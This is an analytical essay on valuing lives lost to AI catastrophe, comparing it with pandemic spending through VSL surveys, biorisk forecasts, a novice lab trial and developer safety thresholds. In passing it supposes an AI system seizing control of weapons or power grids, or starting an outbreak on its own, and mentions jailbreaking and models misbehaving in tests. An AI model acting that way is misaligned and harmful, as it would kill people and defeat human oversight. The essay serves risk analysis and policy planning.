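Budgets reflect political convenience as well as what people value, so economists and psychologists also ask people directly. Using a value of life from pandemics for AI means assuming that preventing a death is worth the same whether a virus, a terrorist or an AI system would have caused it, and whether the victim would have died alone or with everyone else. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly with dangers far smaller than extinction.

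### Deaths from terrorism, disasters and traffic

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of policies that would prevent deaths from different causes, with traffic deaths as the benchmark. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, respondents valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death. If preventing a traffic death is valued at the usual $10 million, preventing a natural-disaster death is valued at a little over $5 million.

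Viscusi attributes the gap partly to dread and to people's lack of control over their exposure to terrorism. People also suspect that residents of disaster-prone areas take more risk because they expect help afterwards. That suspicion hardly applies to a new virus or to AI, since nobody can avoid either by moving. But people could protect themselves from Covid-19, though not from an AI system that killed everyone, so preventing a death from AI might deserve a premium.

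In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) start from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $6.5 million and argue that dread, ambiguity and lack of control might double it for terrorism. If the same doubling applied to AI but not to pandemics, a value based on pandemics would be half what it should be for AI. That error is small compared with the disagreement over the probability of an AI catastrophe.

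Even those of Viscusi's respondents who faced little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths much more than preventing disaster deaths. People will therefore support protection that mainly benefits others, which helps the case for AI safety. But these respondents were protecting fellow Americans, and most of the people whom AI safety research might save live outside the United States.

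### Many deaths at once

Suppose one danger will certainly kill 200 people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The cost-benefit formula values all three alike because each has 200 expected deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who devised the example, thinks a government should deal with the third danger first, because losing 200 million people would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion. Given two risks with the same expected deaths, a catastrophe-averse person would rather face the one whose death toll varies less.

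If most people thought deaths in one catastrophe were worse than the same number in separate accidents, the VSL would understate the case for preventing both pandemics and AI catastrophes. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 survey results, of which three show this catastrophe aversion, thirteen show the opposite preference and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. Only 23 percent wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents instead of small ones.

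Some of these answers reflect a concern for fairness. In one experiment, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders exposed to a deadly disease. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with 15 percent. Expected deaths were ten either way, and all but one participant chose equal doses, even though the death toll varies slightly more under that option. This result has little bearing on AI, because an event that kills everyone affects people equally.

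In another experiment, participants said officials should be held accountable for repeated small accidents but excused rare large ones as chance. An AI catastrophe would be hard to excuse as chance, because companies would have built the system that caused it.

Nuclear power is the closest of the review's cases to AI. Itaoka and colleagues asked people what they would pay to reduce deaths from fossil-fuel and nuclear power, and found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents that could kill thousands. Respondents focused on how many people an accident would kill and gave little attention to how likely it was. Rheinberger found the opposite attitude towards road accidents, which are familiar and partly under drivers' control. If people think of AI as they think of nuclear power, the VSL may understate what they would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

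The size of the effect is very hard to estimate. Rheinberger fitted a formula in which an accident with *d* deaths is as bad as *d*^γ single deaths, and found a γ of 0.84 for road accidents. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 330 single deaths. If we extend the formula to the deaths of all 340 million Americans, they would count as about 15 million single deaths, which lowers a VSL of $10 million to about $430,000. The 1.2 million American deaths from Covid-19 would count as about 130,000, a smaller proportional reduction, so the AI risk at which an AI programme and a pandemic programme must be equally effective rises from 0.035 to about 0.09 percent per decade.

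With a γ of 1.1, the loss of all Americans would instead be seven times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Raising γ from 0.84 to 1.1 increases the value of preventing extinction more than 150-fold. Rheinberger's participants considered roads with between one and six deaths a year, and most of the other surveys involved fewer than 1,000 lives at risk, so we can't infer from any of them which γ applies to extinction. They do show that people don't automatically give extra weight to deaths that occur together.

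### Extinction and near-extinction

Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether that is enough by comparing three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the difference between peace and 99 percent is much larger if we count only people alive now. If we count all generations equally, Parfit argued, the difference between 99 and 100 percent is larger, because extinction prevents every later generation from living.

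Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Respondents thought humanity needs to prevent extinction, but they didn't judge it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. The researchers conclude that people focus mainly on the immediate deaths and suffering, which are almost as great when a few survive.

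More respondents found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues asked about an animal species, described a way for humanity to end with less direct harm, or prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. Respondents also found it uniquely bad when extinction meant losing a utopian future. Answers to surveys about AI could therefore depend on whether the question mentions the prosperity AI might bring or only the danger.

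These findings suggest that valuing a catastrophe as the sum of its individual deaths does not understate how bad people first think it is, but may understate how bad they think it is after considering the future. The study doesn't show whether the sum is too high, because respondents compared two enormous catastrophes with each other. They did not compare either one with billions of separate deaths or put a price on it.

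The choice between these two judgements can decide the budget, since at a 1 percent risk the corrected Jones model supports spending only if a future generation counts. A government that followed people's first reactions would then spend nothing. According to Warren, the editor of the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, the researchers conclude that if extinction is uniquely bad, "we should arguably invest much more" in preventing it. Whether extinction is uniquely bad is an ethical question that their survey can't settle.

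People who pay to reduce their own risk of death may partly be paying to spare their families grief. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective, should all take the same one. Each person's chance of dying stays the same, but it is unlikely that some of them will be left mourning the others. Extinction leaves no mourners either, so adding up individual VSLs may count grief that would never occur. But many people care that others will outlive them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Ordinary VSL studies can't measure the value of that, because they concern small risks in a world that goes on.

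### Philosophers who doubt that extinction is bad

Chevalier suggests that the public may see extinction as less costly than the sum of individual risks, and adds that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad. She cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, but his *Who Cares?* (2021) sets out three arguments for indifference to extinction and rejects each.

Pessimists such as Arthur Schopenhauer and David Benatar hold that a typical life contains more suffering than happiness. Tännsjö answers that evolution favored people who are mostly happy, since happy creatures want to go on living. This dispute hardly affects willingness to pay, which depends on how much people want to live.

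Another argument, which Tännsjö calls actualism, is that morality concerns only people who exist at some time, so nobody has a duty to bring new people into existence. There will be a last generation whatever we do, and an actualist doesn't think it morally better for that generation to come later. Tännsjö objects that an actualist would have to accept creating people whose lives are barely worth living when we could have created the same number with wonderful lives. Actualism still counts the deaths of everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes. It therefore supports the Jones model's baseline, which gives future generations no weight, and offers no reason to go below it.

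Deep ecologists value the variety of species and think fewer people would leave more room for other life. This argument would lower the value of preventing both human extinction and a large pandemic.

Tännsjö himself believes that each additional happy life makes the world better, so he considers extinction far worse than the deaths it involves. He accepts what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than ten billion extremely happy people. Many voters would reject that, and a budget that depends on it would be hard to defend in a legislature.

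He also suggests that many people, including politicians, may do little about global heating because they think extinction doesn't matter. Schubert and colleagues found that the people they surveyed did think it matters. Low spending on extinction risks is therefore more likely to come from politics, or from doubts about the danger and the remedies, than from indifference to human survival.

### Why agreement in a poll is not willingness to pay

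Some American voters agreed in a 2023 poll that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and some said in a November 2026 exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Neither poll measures willingness to pay, because respondents did not have to give anything up. A voter who agrees with the 2023 statement might accept a $10 billion programme, which costs each American $29, but refuse a $3 trillion programme, which costs each American $8,800.

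To measure willingness to pay in a survey, researchers would describe a programme, say how much it lowers the risk and name a tax. They would vary the tax between respondents, and the share who accept each amount would show how demand falls as the price rises. Economists have used surveys to value mortality risk during a pandemic, as in *Valuing mortality risk reductions in the time of COVID-19*. But a survey about AI would also have to give respondents a probability on which experts disagree.

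The question should also make clear that everyone will pay. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, six players each received €40 and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, each player kept what remained of their money. Otherwise they had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Each player was certain to keep €20 if everyone contributed €2 a round, but would keep only €4 on average if nobody contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, though more succeeded in later versions where players could talk to one another. A researcher who asked for a voluntary donation to AI safety might therefore mistake distrust of other donors for low willingness to pay.

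Most of the surveys on large accidents avoid this problem by asking respondents to choose as if they ran public policy. But respondents usually ignore the cost of their choices, and the choices can only be hypothetical. The surveys show which deaths people would prevent first, but not how much tax they would pay to prevent them.

### When answers ignore the size of the risk

People struggle to put a price on unfamiliar dangers, and small changes in a question's wording can reverse their answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, respondents chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the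 gamble. A survey about AI could have the same problem if some respondents read that a programme lowers the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.9 percent and others read that it raises the chance of survival from 99 to 99.1 percent.

Answers can also change after an accident. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, people living near a Chinese nuclear plant considered a nuclear accident much more likely and its risk less acceptable. Surveys taken just after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might therefore give higher figures than surveys a year later, even if the attack gave little evidence about extinction. People will not necessarily pay extra because the probability is unknown. Rheinberger and Treich cite experiments in which people preferred unknown odds to known ones when they faced unlikely losses.

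The fault that matters most for AI budgets is that answers barely change with the amount of protection. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that people became largely insensitive to the number of lives a programme saved as the number at risk grew, which psychologists call "psychophysical numbing". People can feel the loss of one person, but losing 20,000 doesn't feel twice as bad as losing 10,000. The respondents who gave little weight to the probability of a nuclear accident had a similar difficulty with chances.

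Suppose a survey finds that people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. The table shows how much the same people might say they would pay to remove a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone, under three assumptions about how their answers grow with the risk.

| How answers grow with the risk | Payment to remove a 0.1% risk | Payment to remove a 1% risk | Implied VSL at 0.1% | Implied VSL at 1% |
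|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, as Jones assumes | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| With the square root of the risk | $3,200 | $10,000 | $3.2 million | $1 million |
| Not at all | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |

In the last row, people offer the same $1,000 for protection that saves ten times as many expected lives. Across 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 billion, or about 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years. A government couldn't tell from this total whether voters thought they were removing a 0.1 percent risk or a 1 percent risk. It also couldn't use the survey to decide how much to raise the budget if new evidence showed the danger was ten times greater.

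Some of the flattening is reasonable, since few people could raise $100,000. Limited income explains much less of it at 0.1 percent, because $10,000 spread over ten years is $1,000 a year.

The bias can also raise the estimate. If someone would pay $100 for any reduction in risk, their implied VSL is $1 million when the researcher asks about a 1-in-10,000 reduction and $100 million when the researcher asks about a 1-in-1,000,000 reduction. An advocate could therefore get almost any value of life by choosing the size of the reduction.

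Researchers can test whether people's offers scale with the size of a risk reduction by giving separate groups different reductions. For AI, they could tell one group that the starting risk is 1 percent and another that it is 0.1 percent, then ask both about a programme that removes a twentieth of the risk. The programme would lower each person's risk by 1 in 2,000 in the first case and 1 in 20,000 in the second. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the groups should offer about $5,000 and $500. If both offered about the same, the government could not use either answer to set a budget.

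## Pandemics caused with AI help: where the two budgets overlap

Surveys about extinction from AI rarely specify how people would die, but a government needs to know this to choose what to fund. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring would help if someone used an AI system to start a pandemic, but not if an AI system took control of weapons or power grids. How much a pandemic budget also protects against AI therefore depends on how much of the AI risk involves a pathogen.

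A person could misuse AI to cause an outbreak, or an AI system could cause one on its own. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. The best forecasts concern epidemics that people cause, with or without AI help.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The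 superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most respondents didn't expect AI to pass this test until after 2030. In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed it. TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could therefore be five times more likely than a year earlier.

Later forecasts don't support this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after SecureBio had published its result. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not the same, and some may not have known about o3, but the test seems to have been a weaker sign of danger than the 2025 group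 had expected. The middle half of the new forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

### What safeguards would be worth

The institute also asked the 2025 group to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert then put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and kept them proprietary, and if the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

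These answers are a rare attempt to estimate *e*, the effectiveness that Jones had to guess. In the experts' estimates, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points of risk, or 68 percent. AI added 0.95 points to the 0.3 percent baseline, so the safeguards remove 89 percent of the added risk. The experts estimated how much specific safeguards would change the chance of actual deaths, whereas OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often a model misbehaved in tests.

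The 68 percent figure still comes from respondents judging a hypothetical scenario. They considered the measures together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The screening rule also applies to biology companies, not AI developers, and it may already be partly in place. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a *Science* headline announcing new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

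The money value of the safeguards depends on how many people such an epidemic would kill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the danger from individuals or very small groups. If AI made another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates able to produce a virus like influenza, and also helped attackers plan, he expects the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. This is also a rise of 0.85 percentage points, so it implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

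If the safeguards prevented epidemics of that size, they would save an expected 12,000 lives a year. Righetti values these at about $100 billion, or more than $8 million each, which is close to an American VSL. At the global average of $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues used for vaccine factories, the same lives would be worth about $16 billion. About 500 of the 12,000 would be American lives, worth $5 billion a year at $10 million each.

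That value applies to a world where half of non-experts can make influenza. If a government put the chance of reaching that world at one in ten, the safeguards would be worth about $500 million a year to the United States, fifty times CAISI's annual appropriation. Companies would bear most of the safeguards' cost, which neither the institute nor Righetti estimates.

Righetti's numbers are also very uncertain. His 90 percent range for the higher risk runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, gave a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and about 6,000 additional deaths, half his figure.

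### A laboratory test with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the claim that AI gives untrained people laboratory skills. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on tasks that model the making of a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

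Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but so few finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling of the chance of success. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

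The result surprised most of the forecasters. Before seeing it, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30 and 40 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

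These forecasters think other things besides laboratory skill prevent attacks. Asked to suppose that a new trial found a fivefold gain, with a success rate of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, they put the risk at 0.7 percent, roughly double their earlier figure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers a reason. People who want to commit such an attack rarely have the expertise and resources, so successful attacks are very rare. AI could narrow the gap in expertise, but the article stresses that warnings about AI biorisk rest on limited evidence.

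The trial used mid-2025 models, which companies have since replaced. For SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, though nobody can tell how many of the participants who got wrong advice would have failed anyway. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

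### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the novices used, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. In its July 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. In June, Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

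The CB-2 threshold has also changed from describing help for moderately resourced teams with expert support to requiring that a model could replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a model below CB-2 today may not have been below the old version. In an outside review of the decision on the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out how much that decision depended on tests that take a lot of human labour.

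The system cards and the trial are compatible. Anthropic applies CB-1 protections as a precaution and considers skilled attackers as well as beginners, while Hong and colleagues tested beginners on models that are now a year old. But neither gives a government the probability of an attack. A threshold describes what a model can do, and *p* also depends on how many people would try, how many would be caught and how often an outbreak would spread. Righetti's model and the institute's conditional forecasts are attempts to estimate *p*, but so far they rely on judgement.

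### Which measures work against both risks

Early detection, protective equipment and fast vaccines limit an outbreak whether it began in an animal or a laboratory. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published by War on the Rocks, a bioengineering researcher argues that current AI tools help people alter existing viruses but can't invent one from nothing. The main defence against AI-assisted attacks is therefore the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

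The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends investing in pandemic preparedness and AI safeguards together. Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures protect against any outbreak, while testing and safeguarding AI models helps only where AI contributes to the danger. Screening orders for genetic material can stop attackers whether or not they use AI, but it can't stop a natural epidemic.

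Researchers have not measured how much of the AI risk involves pathogens. In an expert survey by Saeri and co-authors, reported in the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria's article *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, experts gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, and the same chance from dangerous AI capabilities. Those categories may overlap, the weapons are not all biological, and a million deaths is enough to count as a catastrophe. The 30 percent in the following example is only an illustration.

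### Counting the shared benefit once

Suppose the 1 percent chance per decade of an AI catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans is split so that 30 percent of the risk comes from AI-assisted pandemics. Expected deaths per decade are then 1.02 million from AI-assisted pandemics and 2.38 million from other AI catastrophes. Covid-scale natural pandemics add 120,000.

A pandemic programme costs $100 billion over the decade. It prevents 5 percent of deaths from natural pandemics but only 2 percent of deaths from AI-assisted ones, because a pathogen that could kill everyone would be harder to stop. Each life is worth $10 million.

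| Source of deaths | Expected American deaths | Share prevented | Lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 120,000 | 5% | 6,000 | $60 billion |
| AI-assisted pandemics | 1,020,000 | 2% | 20,400 | $204 billion |
| AI without a pathogen | 2,380,000 | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 3,520,000 | | 26,400 | $264 billion |

The programme costs $100 billion and returns only $60 billion if we count natural pandemics alone. Counting the AI risk as well raises its value to more than twice its cost. It would still break even if only 6 percent of the AI risk involved pathogens. But if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the programme would return only about $80 billion, less than it costs.

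Even if the AI danger turned out to be imaginary, the government would recover more than half its money through the $60 billion. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic items have the same kind of fallback.

Suppose the government wants to prevent 2 percent of all expected deaths from AI, or 68,000 deaths. The pandemic programme already prevents 20,400 of them, so measures aimed at AI itself need to prevent only 47,600. The AI budget can therefore shrink by what it would have cost to prevent those 20,400 deaths through AI measures. That might be a lot or very little, so a 30 percent smaller target does not imply a 30 percent smaller budget, let alone a cut of $100 billion.

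The government also has to decide where to record the $100 billion cost. One fair method divides it in proportion to the benefits, which puts $77 billion under AI and $23 billion under pandemics. If the government recorded the full cost under both, it would appear to have spent $200 billion. If it counted the $204 billion of AI benefit under both, the programme would seem to return $468 billion instead of $264 billion.

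Britain's recent spending shows how easily the same money could be counted in both budgets. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country against biological threats, backed by up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in AI model credits, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is also spending £65 million on surveillance and medical countermeasures and an extra £120 million on its AI Security Institute. All £285 million of public money could reasonably be counted as AI safety spending, and £165 million of it could also be counted as pandemic spending. Adding the two totals would give £450 million, which is £165 million more than the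 government is spending.

The probabilities can also cause double counting. Ord, for example, estimates the risks from engineered pandemics and from AI separately. If his figure for engineered pandemics includes attacks made with AI help, a government that also assigns 30 percent of the AI risk to pathogens counts those attacks twice. The government should put each possible catastrophe under only one heading before multiplying anything.

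Finally, the two kinds of protection would prevent some of the same deaths. In the institute's scenario, safeguards adopted by AI companies and gene-synthesis firms removed 89 percent of the risk of the smaller epidemics the experts considered. If they reduced the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic by the same share, only about 107,000 of the 1.02 million expected deaths would remain. The pandemic programme would then save 2,100 people from AI-assisted pandemics instead of 20,400, its total benefit would fall to about $81 billion, and it would no longer cover its cost. A government that plans to require the safeguards should therefore value the pandemic programme based on the risk that would remain with them in place.
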